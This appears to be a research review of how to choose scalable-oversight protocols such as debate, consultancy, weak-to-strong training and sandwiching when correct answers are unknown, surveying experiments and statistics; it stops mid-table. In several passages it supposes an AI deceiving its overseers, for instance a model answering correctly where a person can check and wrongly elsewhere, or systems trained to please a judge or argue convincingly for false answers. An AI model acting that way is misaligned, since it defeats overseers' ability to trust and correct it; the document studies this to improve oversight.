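# Choosing an AI oversight protocol by experiment when the right answers are unknown

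## What is being tuned, and why the answers run out

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for using the judgement of a weaker overseer, either a person or a smaller model, to evaluate or train a stronger AI system. Companies already train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. The study of what to do when they no longer can is called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as reliable supervision that keeps working once models have reached roughly human level.

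Someone has to choose among several oversight protocols and their settings. Where there is ground truth (correct answers known independently of both the overseer and the system being overseen), they can choose by experiment, running every candidate and keeping the one that gives the most correct verdicts. But protocols matter most on tasks where nobody can check the answer, and correct verdicts can't be counted there. The remaining option is to choose using tasks with known answers and hope that the choice holds on tasks without them.

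### The main protocols

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, usually for opposing answers, and the judge picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. They hoped that two equally able debaters, each playing to win, would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they could, so that a judge unable to find the right answer could still recognise it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a version run at Google DeepMind, in which two copies of a strong language model exchange arguments for three rounds and a weaker language model rules on the transcript.

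In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge may question the system before ruling. Kenton and colleagues made the consultant argue for the correct answer in one run and a wrong answer in another. This imitates the worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Consultancy is mostly a baseline for debate, since it shows how the judge responds to an advocate who has no opponent.

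In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels to see how far it outperforms the weaker one. Collin Burns and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, scored it by the performance gap recovered (PGR). The gap is the difference in performance between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels, and the PGR is the share of that gap that a method closes. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on true labels 80%, and the one trained on weak labels 75%, the method closes 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 75%. Calculating the PGR requires true labels, both to train the comparison model and to score all three models.

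### The settings

The broadest choice is the type of protocol. Within debate or consultancy, a designer also chooses the number of rounds, the judge model, its prompt, whether to train it for judging, and whether the stronger system picks its own side or is assigned one. Some of these settings seem to matter little. Kenton and colleagues cut the exchange from three rounds to one and saw no significant change in the judge's accuracy. Adding six worked examples to the judge's prompt gave no significant gain, and asking the judge to reason in writing before ruling either made no difference or did harm. Whether the stronger system picked its own side mattered more. When it chose a wrong answer, weak judges caught the error far more often in open debate, where an opponent argued back, than in open consultancy. They did slightly worse in open debate when it chose correctly.

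Other settings apply beyond a single exchange. A designer who chains oversight steps, so that a person checks a weak model that checks a stronger one, must choose the number of steps. The designer must also decide when to stop training a system against an overseer, because a system trained for too long may learn to please the overseer rather than to be right. Any protocol that ends in a score needs a threshold above which an output is accepted without further checks. Two protocol types, three round counts, four judge models and five prompts already make 120 combinations, and the best score among so many is partly due to luck.

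### The choice, stated formally

The accuracy of an oversight protocol p, written A(p, c, D), is the share of items in a set of tasks D on which the final verdict is right when the capability gap is c. The capability gap is how much stronger the overseen system is than the overseer on a stated measure, such as the difference between their scores on a common test. Experimenters tune the protocol on a proxy task, which has known answers and stands in for the task that matters. On a frontier task, no available overseer or expert can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Experimenters pick the p with the highest measured accuracy on the proxy, at whatever gap today's models allow, but they want the p that maximises A(p, c, D) when D is the frontier task and c is the gap that will hold there.

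For two protocols p and q, the lead of p over q at the frontier breaks up exactly:

frontier lead = measured proxy lead + (true proxy lead − measured proxy lead) + (frontier lead − true proxy lead)

Suppose p beats q by 6 points in the experiment, but its true lead on the proxy is 4 points and it trails q by 3 at the frontier. The first bracket is then −2 and the second is −7.

The first bracket is sampling noise, which shrinks with more questions. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks. An accuracy near 75% on 128 questions has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and a hundred times as many questions would cut that to a tenth. The second bracket measures how the comparison between protocols changes from proxy to frontier, and labelling more proxy items doesn't reduce it. If every protocol loses 15 points at the frontier, their order stays the same. The order can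 change when the move to the frontier affects one protocol's accuracy more than another's.

The ranking of two protocols can change just because the stronger system is right more or less often. In an invented example, a judge in open consultancy rules correctly 90% of the time when the stronger system has chosen the right answer and 20% when it has chosen the wrong one. In open debate, the figures are 80% and 50%. The judge is then right more often with consultancy if the stronger system is right on more than three quarters of the questions, and with debate if it is right on fewer. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the stronger model chose correctly on 88% of the questions about a text and 71% of those with images. Those rates fall on either side of three quarters, so they would reverse the order in this example without any change in the judge, and at the frontier nobody knows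 how often the stronger system is right.

Overfitting to the proxy works the same way. The protocol is chosen for features of the proxy task that the frontier task lacks. In the same study's reading tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Debate helped most judges on these tasks, but on questions without a hidden article it gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. A frontier task may have no article to quote from.

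Comparisons of language models give some idea of how much rankings can change. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ranked models on tests of common sense and on the practical tasks that such tests are supposed to predict. Models typically moved by six or seven places between the two rankings, and the two top threes had little overlap. Rankings of protocols could be more or less stable than this.

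### What the verdicts alone can settle

Even without labels, an experimenter can run two protocols on frontier items and compare their verdicts. Suppose p and q each give a yes/no verdict on the same 1,000 items and disagree on 100. On each of the 900 agreements both are right or both are wrong, so the item adds the same amount to both scores and cancels from the difference. On each disagreement exactly one of them is right. If p is right on k of the 100, q is right on the other 100 − k, and

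A(p) − A(q) = (k − (100 − k)) / 1,000 = (2k − 100) / 1,000.

Since k lies between 0 and 100, the lead lies between −10 and +10 points. In general, two protocols' accuracies can differ by at most the share of items on which they disagree. If two protocols disagree on 1% of the frontier items, choosing the less accurate one lowers accuracy across all the frontier items by at most one point, so the cheaper one is good enough.

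The bound doesn't show which protocol is better, however. If we take any set of true answers and flip those for the 100 disputed items, k becomes 100 − k and the leader changes, but every verdict stays the same. No analysis of the verdicts can therefore pick the winner without a further assumption. The 900 agreements also don't show how accurate either protocol is, because both could be wrong on all of them. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested models on four sets of financial questions and found that they gave 60% of their wrong answers with high consistency.

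Scarce expert labels should therefore go to the disagreements. Labeling the 100 disputed items gives the exact lead, and labeling the other 900 would add nothing to the comparison. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons between classifiers on nine datasets, and labels on the disagreements were enough to settle every choice based on accuracy. Focusing on disagreements helps a lot even when the experts cannot label all of them. Suppose p is right on 60 of the 100, a true lead of 2 points over the whole pool, and the experts have time for 50 labels. If they draw the 50 at random from the whole pool, about five will be disputed items, and the estimated lead will have a standard error of 4.4 points, which is too large to be useful. If they draw all 50 from the disputed items, the standard error is 1.0 point. *Rates of convergence in active learning*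 (2011) gives the general reason. Inside the region of disagreement, the difference between two classifiers equals their overall difference divided by that region's share of the items. Here the share is one tenth, so a lead of 2 points becomes a lead of 20.

*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) uses the method to compare an old and a new classifier of heart rhythms on 4,302 recordings. Experts labelled only the 307 recordings on which the two disagreed, which cut the labelling by 93%. The new classifier performed better, and did so again on a second, fully labelled set of recordings from other patients. To estimate absolute scores as well, Musgrove and colleagues had to assume that the old classifier still performed as it had in an earlier trial, where its specificity (the share of actual negatives it classifies correctly) was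 72.7%. On the second set its specificity was 81.4%, so the assumption did not hold for those patients.

The cancellation holds for accuracy but not for some other scores, such as F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and suits an overseer who screens for rare harmful outputs. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items and three disagreements. Even when the disputed labels and the total number of positives are known, the two classifiers' F1 scores can be 0.20 and 0, or 0.80 and 0.86, which reverses their ranking, depending on which of the agreed items are positive. A similar problem arises with acceptance thresholds. Kuboyama also compared classifiers that accept their most confident verdicts first. The disagreement labels settled none of those 108 choices, because two classifiers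 can give the same verdict with different confidence.

### Substitutes for expert labels

When experts are scarce, a strong model can be used to label the test items. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this can reverse the ranking of the systems being tested. Suppose the labelling model is right on 80% of yes/no items, and two better candidates are right on all of those plus some of the rest, for totals of 85% and 90%. The 90% candidate correctly contradicts the labelling model on 10% of the items, but these answers are marked wrong, so it scores 90%. The 85% candidate contradicts it on only 5% and scores 95%. A small set of true labels can remove this bias, but when the labelling model is no more accurate than the system under test, even the best possible correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

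Another way around the missing sign requires at least three protocols and a strong assumption. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) show in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* how to rank yes/no predictors from their verdicts alone, provided that their errors are independent and most of the predictors beat chance. If verdicts are coded as +1 and −1, the covariance between predictors i and j is (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²), where π is the average of a predictor's accuracy on true yes items and its accuracy on true no items, and b is the share of yes items minus the share of no items. Two predictors have only one covariance, which cannot rank them because it stays the same if their accuracies are swapped. With a third predictor, dividing the covariance of 1 and 3 by that of 2 and 3 gives (2π₁ − 1)/(2π₂ − 1), and a ratio above one ranks predictor 1 higher.

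The independence assumption is unlikely to hold for oversight protocols, because competing protocols usually oversee the same system and often share a judge, so they tend to fail on the same items. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable, so using different models helps less than one might hope. Ranking without labels can still come close to the true order. *EigenBench* (2025) had 15 models judge one another on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, without showing them the answers. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of neighbours away from the true one, where a full reversal would take 105. But this distance could be measured only because GPQA has an answer key.

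### Harder benchmarks and later answers

Tuning on a harder benchmark, as is usually advised, brings the proxy nearer to the frontier but cannot reach it, because every benchmark has an answer key and the frontier begins where nobody can establish the answers. A ranking that holds at several levels of difficulty deserves more trust than one found at a single level, but it must still be extrapolated from the hardest gradable task to the ungradable one. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), an evaluator can only use marking rules that treat two cases alike if it cannot tell them apart. Harder items put more strain on the system under test but do not help the evaluator distinguish more cases.

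Some tasks only look like frontier tasks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that no single expert can answer, but where a specialist may be able to rule out one option. Enough of these labels give an unbiased estimate of a system's accuracy. Pooling experts this way extends the range of tasks that can be scored, though it still depends on each expert being right within their own field.

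Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many tasks in AI safety research have no clear criteria for success, and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Their example is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. An obvious proxy task is predicting the results of existing honesty tests, but skill at this is of little use if those tests don't measure honesty. Nobody can directly measure how well that skill transfers to designing the experiment without a way to grade the design.

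Some frontier tasks become gradable later. An overseer who cannot judge today whether a proposed drug will work can wait for the trial, and a conjecture may eventually be proved. An experimenter who has stored the verdicts of several protocols can then score them all, starting with the items on which they disagreed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing protocols on finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in a model's training data. However, late answers often arrive only for proposals that somebody accepted and tried, so an overseer's wrongful rejections go undetected. The scores also reflect the capability gap at the time the protocols ran, and by the time a five-year trial ends, the systems that need oversight will be much stronger.

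On other tasks the answer never comes, or comes too late to be useful. A government that follows one policy does not learn what the alternative would have done. Physicists could safely believe in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiment and theory disposed of it between 1887 and 1905, because the mistake hurt nobody in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on whether an AI system is safe to deploy cannot wait for its mistakes to be corrected in this way. An overseer that wrongly approves a dangerous system may learn of the mistake only from the harm the system causes.

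## Sandwiching: non-experts oversee and experts mark the result

An experiment can reveal an overseer's mistakes without harm if it uses a task that other people understand better. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed such a design, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model could do better than one group of people but worse than another. The less skilled group oversees the model, and the more skilled group marks the result. Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3, then a leading language model, had been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician had read, along with a great deal of outdated and false material. In the experiment, people without medical training would have to get sound advice from it without ever consulting a clinician or a medical text.

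Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a research programme. They count a model as capable of a task if a modest amount of training on good examples would make it perform well, and as misaligned if it is capable but does badly when simply asked. The non-experts try to bring the model's performance up to its capability. In the "inner loop", they work on the model with prompts, further training or a protocol such as debate until they are convinced that its answers are good. The experts then mark the answers and compare them with those of a model they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers use the marks to revise the protocol, and the non-experts start again. After enough rounds, the researchers can say whether any protocol of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such protocols fail and how much harm the failures would do.

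The tuning happens in the outer loop and depends on expert answers. If the researchers try ten protocols and keep the one with the highest marks, their choice is based on the experts' answers, even though the experts never speak to the non-experts. The winning score will also be too high. Suppose all ten protocols are equally good, each giving the right answer 75% of the time, and the researchers try each one on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard error is 4.3 points, and the best of the ten scores will be about 82% on average. Running the chosen protocol again on new questions corrects the score. Bowman and colleagues set the harder goal of non-experts getting the inner loop right at the first attempt, without expert feedback, on a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. A protocol that needed twenty rounds of expert marking to work in medicine would still have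 to work in another field, such as contract law, without any.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the inner loop once, using the simplest protocol available, a conversation. The non-experts could question a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, a weak model by today's standards, but could not retrain it. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used four-option exam questions from MMLU, which go up to professional level. The other used four-option questions from QuALITY about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it.

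| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model beat the model's best score by about ten points. But the researchers used the answer key for more than the final marking. They needed it to identify and exclude one person from each task who had scored so well alone (84% and 89%) that the model had nothing to add. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This seems to have taught participants little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first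 and second halves.

Without the answer key, the participants could have judged their answers only by their own confidence. The pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were right. An inner loop ends when the non-experts are convinced, so it could have ended with almost one in five of these answers wrong.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

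Bowman and colleagues described how participants cross-examined the assistant by asking for single facts before the answer, putting each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the transcripts to see whether this questioning explained the gain. They also had transcripts from a replication with a stronger model.

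On MMLU, participants took an average of 5.60 turns on questions they got wrong and 4.52 on those they got right. Each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. In the replication, the averages were 5.80 and 3.61, and the odds fell by 15% per turn. Participants who restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no significant link between turns and accuracy in either set of transcripts. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter conference version of the same work, adds that accuracy on MMLU was highest when participants did not consult the assistant at all. It suggests that much of the gain may have come from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy was of little use on QuALITY, where nobody had time to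 read the story.

The turn counts are weak evidence by themselves. Hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, so the same pattern could appear even if cross-examination helped.

By deferring to a model on the questions they can't answer, a person can outscore both the model and their own unaided result without checking anything the model says. A person who knows 60% of the answers and defers to a model that is right on 70% of the rest scores 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88%. If the model is also right on 70% of the questions the person can answer, the pair beats the model by 18 points and the person alone by 28. If the model is wrong on every question the person can't answer, the pair scores 60%, and the person has no way of noticing the model's errors.

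The MMLU results of 2022 fit this strategy closely. With four options, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If they defer to the model instead of guessing, and it is right on 57.2% of those questions (its overall accuracy), they score 75.6%. Bowman and colleagues measured 75.4%. The match is partly luck. The model was probably less accurate than usual on questions that people didn't know, but good prompting would have made it more accurate. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, almost five points below the measured score. On that task, participants asked the assistant for quotations and could check them against the story.

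To see what happens as models improve, let k be the share of questions that the person knows, s the model's accuracy on those questions, and r its accuracy on the others. The pair scores k + (1 − k)r and the model alone scores ks + (1 − k)r, so

lead of the pair over the model = k(1 − s).

The pair's lead comes entirely from the model's mistakes on questions that the person could have answered anyway. With k at 60%, the lead shrinks from 18 points to 0.6 as s rises from 70% to 99%. On a frontier task, k is close to zero and the pair's score is r. Deferring is then no longer oversight, because the person accepts whatever the model answers. A deceptive model could answer correctly wherever the person knows the answer and wrongly elsewhere, and the person would have no reason to stop trusting it.

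Expert marks in an outer loop would not expose this while the model was mostly right, because non-experts who deferred to it would get good marks. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a protocol does better than simply deferring to the model, and whether it keeps working as questions get harder and models get stronger.

### Experiments where people know little

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on questions that few participants could answer. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. A participant who accepted all the model's answers without checking them would have scored 75%.

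In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Recchia and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's own 75%. Each question had two options, so a score of 55% means people knew only about 10% of the answers. Even perfect use of the deferring strategy would therefore have put them just 2.5 points ahead of the model. They finished four points behind because they overruled the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

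Half of these participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the analysis showed no significant overall benefit from the arguments. When the model was wrong, however, participants who had read the arguments were right more often. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern with weak models as judges.

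The experiment also produced 72 conversations in which the participant reached the right answer although the model had given the wrong one beforehand. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer by combining its responses to different questions. These participants did oversee the model, but a method that relies on contradictions will catch fewer errors as models become more consistent, and it would be of little use against a model that can deceive competently.

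In the main experiment, people had more time and could check the model's claims. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. One group also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%. Neither did better than someone who accepted every answer. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Seeing those answers may have held the others back, but ten people are too few to show this.

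Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. The effect also appeared in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues call it confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Poor guidance from GPT-4 may have contributed. For the twelve questions it got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested lines of research would help a non-expert reach the right answer.

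This is a serious problem for sandwiching, because the non-experts decide when the inner loop is finished. The freelancers became more convinced as they worked, even on the questions where they were being misled. Only the answer key showed which questions those were. Recchia and colleagues tested simple protocols on lay people and did not try multi-round debate, so a stronger protocol or a better-qualified overseer might do better.

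### Overseeing a model that asks the questions

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied the sandwich design to writing the requirements for a website, a task with no single right answer. The user knows roughly what they want but little about software, and starts with a short request, such as a site for sharing recipes. The protocol divides the job into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the model asks the user to choose or rank options, and the user may reply that they don't care or don't know. The model records the preference and adjusts the remaining questions. Once it has covered the tree, a strong model writes the requirements document.

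Language models wrote descriptions of 37 real websites, and each description stood for what the user wanted. The score was the share of the description's requirements that the finished document met. With GPT-5 as the writer, the protocol scored 67%, an ordinary conversation 50%, and a coding tool that asked the user nothing 48%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 55%, 36% and 46%. The headline improvement of 54% is the protocol's relative gain over ordinary conversation with Gemini. Its relative gain over the coding tool, which did better than ordinary conversation, was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protocol beat the coding tool by only two points.

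Most of the experts and non-experts in this sandwiching experiment were language models. One model marked the documents against lists of requirements. Another, DeepSeek-R1, played the user and answered from the full target description. Its replies matched those of human annotators 68% of the time, while the annotators matched one another 72% of the time. A simulated user with a full description can always give detailed preferences, which a real beginner may not have. Zhou and colleagues also had one human non-expert work through ten cases, and the scores rose as that person made more decisions.

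Their training experiment is more informative about tuning because it measures separately what a model can learn from the user's reactions and from expert marks. Training the questioning model only to avoid "don't care" replies, which requires no ground truth, raised its average score from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding marks based on the target description raised it to 55.9%. When GPT-5 wrote the documents and updated the tree, the three scores were 61.6%, 62.9% and 65.9%. In both cases, about 70% of the improvement depended on the marks.

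The marks also helped the training carry over to parts of the document it hadn't covered. Zhou and colleagues trained on two of the document's five parts and tested on all five. On the three untrained parts, training on the user's reactions alone lowered the average from 50.0% to 48.7%, while training on both the reactions and the marks raised it to 51.8%. With GPT-5 in the supporting roles, training on the user's reactions alone raised the average from 60.6% to 61.4%. Differences this small could be noise, and they are not evidence that a user's reactions can replace expert marks.

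### When the model passes the experts

Once a model knows more than the experts who mark the results, the experts are just another overseer and can rank protocols wrongly, as the labelling model does in Dorner and colleagues' proof. Using specialists who can each rule out a wrong option would delay this problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes using such specialists' judgements both to design and to evaluate systems of AI agents, and an outer loop could use the judgements in the same way.

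Cotra expected sandwiching to remain useful beyond this point. If a protocol works for people at several skill levels and in several fields, and was built without expert knowledge, there is no particular reason for it to fail just as the model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. Cotra also suggested giving novices and experts the same assistance and comparing the models that each group trains. If the two models behave alike, the protocol has made up for the novices' lack of expertise. Both models could still be wrong, because the assistance could mislead both groups.

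Researchers can test part of Cotra's argument at ability levels where experts can still mark the results. They could first tune a protocol with novices overseeing a model about as able as a student, while experts mark the results. They would then leave the protocol unchanged and have students oversee a model just below expert level, with experts marking only once, at the end. If the protocol that won at the lower level also beat its rivals at the upper level, its ranking would have held for one step up in ability. None of the three teams ran this test.

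The closest available test of the capability gap is a comparison between the first two studies, and the result is discouraging. People who conversed freely with a model scored ten points higher than the best-prompted model on MMLU, but four points lower than the model on Recchia and colleagues' questions. Researchers who had tuned only on MMLU would therefore have approved the protocol. The participants, the models and the number of options also differed between the studies, so the test is not a clean one. But the share of answers that people knew for themselves fell from about 43% to about 10%, which removed most of the possible gain from deferring.

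A test across levels should therefore separately score the questions that the overseers can't answer alone. On those questions k is zero, so plain deference does no better than the model, and a protocol can beat the model only if it corrects more of the model's answers than it spoils. The models tested would still make mostly unintentional mistakes, whereas a more capable system might give deliberately convincing wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues note that debate partly covers this case. It makes even a generally helpful model argue for wrong answers, so non-experts face skilled, misleading arguments while experts can still mark the verdicts.

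## Debate and consultancy ranked on tasks with known answers

Several teams have compared debate with consultancy on tasks with known answers. Each comparison amounts to a round of tuning, because a team that knew only that experiment would have adopted whichever protocol won. The next experiment, with other tasks or judges, shows whether the same protocol would have won again.

### Reading tasks with a hidden story

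Debate won most clearly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The judge answered QuALITY questions about long stories without seeing the stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, read the full story and debated for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong answer. Each debater drafted 16 versions of every argument, and a scoring model picked the most persuasive. A tool marked the quotations that matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only those.

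Language models acting as judges chose correctly 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%. A team would pick debate on these figures, because it leads consultancy by 22 points with model judges and by 10 with human judges.

The arguments helped the judges less than one might infer from the figures. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations, without the arguments. Keeping the arguments but removing the quotation tool lowered accuracy, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. A team that moved debate to a task without checkable quotations would lose the part that helped the judges most.

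The choice of task also favoured debate. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate on ten benchmarks with nothing hidden from the judge, using GPT-4 as both debater and judge. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than a single well-prompted copy of the model. Using a weaker judge, Claude 2, did not help. They then recommended QuALITY for research on debate, with good reason, because the hidden story forces the judge to rely on the debaters and because debaters with the wrong answer rarely concede. On other benchmarks they often do, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. But a team that follows this advice will be testing debate on a task chosen partly because debate works there.

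Khan and colleagues chose the debaters' prompts and settings by win rate, which can be measured without an answer key. Win rate is how often the judge sides with a debater, averaged over both answers. When the researchers compared win rates with the judge's accuracy, they found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. They needed the answer key to discover this difference.

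### Tasks with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the 2023 paper that introduced the hidden-story design, called its task a proxy and warned that debate might behave differently on harder questions. Kenton and colleagues tested this a year later. In three of their nine tasks, they hid an article from the judge. In the other six, they gave the judge and debaters the same material, so the judge could be weaker only in ability. These six covered exam questions, school mathematics solved in code, formal logic, common misconceptions, hard science questions from GPQA, and questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

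Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, so a team that had picked it over consultancy would have been right again. A judge with no help was harder to beat:

| Debate against no help | Weakest judge (Gemma 7B) | Middle judges (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | Judge as strong as the debaters (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, article hidden | Debate no better | Debate wins | Debate wins |
| Knowledge, mathematics, coding, logic | No help wins | Debate wins with GPT-3.5, no clear winner with Gemini 1.0 Pro | No help wins |
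| Questions with images | No test | No test | No clear winner |

Debate's only win in the second row is weak evidence. GPT-3.5's gain had a p-value of 0.037, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, and the study made many such comparisons. In the first row, every judge did better still when it could read the article, so debate partly made up for the experimenters' decision to withhold it.

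The judges' mistakes may explain why debate's lead shrank. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong and found that in 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had picked poor quotations. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts by their strongest judge on formal logic and traced 11 to the judge's own logical errors. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Better debaters can find better quotations, but they can't do the judge's reasoning for it. Having debaters write several drafts of each argument and submit the most persuasive worked on QuALITY but did little elsewhere, perhaps for the same reason. When Kenton and colleagues' debaters chose from four drafts, judges were not noticeably more accurate than with a single draft.

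Results also vary with the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known developments in science and technology, hiding nothing from the judge. People answered a question, read one debate about it and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while that of a separate consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Some of the rise may be an artefact, since the debate group started below chance and random changes of mind would have pulled it up towards 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 85% before the debates. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 79%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant.

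People judging claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also did better with debate, reaching 70.1% accuracy after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate has thus beaten consultancy for human judges on three different kinds of question. With model judges, whether debate is better than no help at all depends on the task and the model. A team that tunes a protocol with model judges because they are cheap may therefore end up with one that works less well for the people who later do the judging.

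### Letting the consultant choose its side

Much of debate's lead over consultancy in these experiments comes from making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes everything the consultant says then scores 50%, and Khan and colleagues' model judges scored only 54%. If the consultant can choose its side, that judge scores whatever the consultant would score answering alone, which was well above 50% on every type of task in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of AI critics, also warns that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse.

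Letting the stronger system choose its side removed debate's lead and in several cases reversed it. On reading tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the remaining tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy. A team choosing a protocol by accuracy would have picked debate when the experimenters assigned the sides, but often not when the system chose.

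However, judges in open consultancy found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Their accuracy came from the consultant's knowledge rather than from catching its mistakes, as when a person defers to a model. If a developer trained the consultant on these verdicts, its wrong answers would receive nearly the same reward as its right ones. Judges in open debate catch more of the wrong answers, so open debate would reduce the risk of rewarding them.

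### Measuring accuracy or the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) conclude in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong target. They illustrate this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust would score well on judge accuracy because today's models mostly answer truthfully. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. But OpenTrust provides no oversight, because the judge would believe a lie as readily as the truth.

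They propose to measure how much better a system does under a protocol by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, with the system arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p_F the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that. The agent score difference (ASD) is

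ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability p_T = 0.8 and a lying one with probability p_F = 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. At an ASD of zero, a system scores equally well by lying or telling the truth, and below zero it scores better by lying. The two probabilities come from separate runs and need not add up to one. But when identical debaters argue simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so p_F is 1 − p_T and the ASD measures only how well the judge does.

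In other protocols the two measures can give conflicting results. In an invented example, a system knows the answer to 90% of the questions and argues for what it believes. In open consultancy, the judge assigns a probability of 0.95 to whatever answer the system argues for. In debate, the judge assigns 0.80 to the true answer, whichever side the system takes.

| | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
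| p_T | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| p_F | 0.95 | 0.20 |
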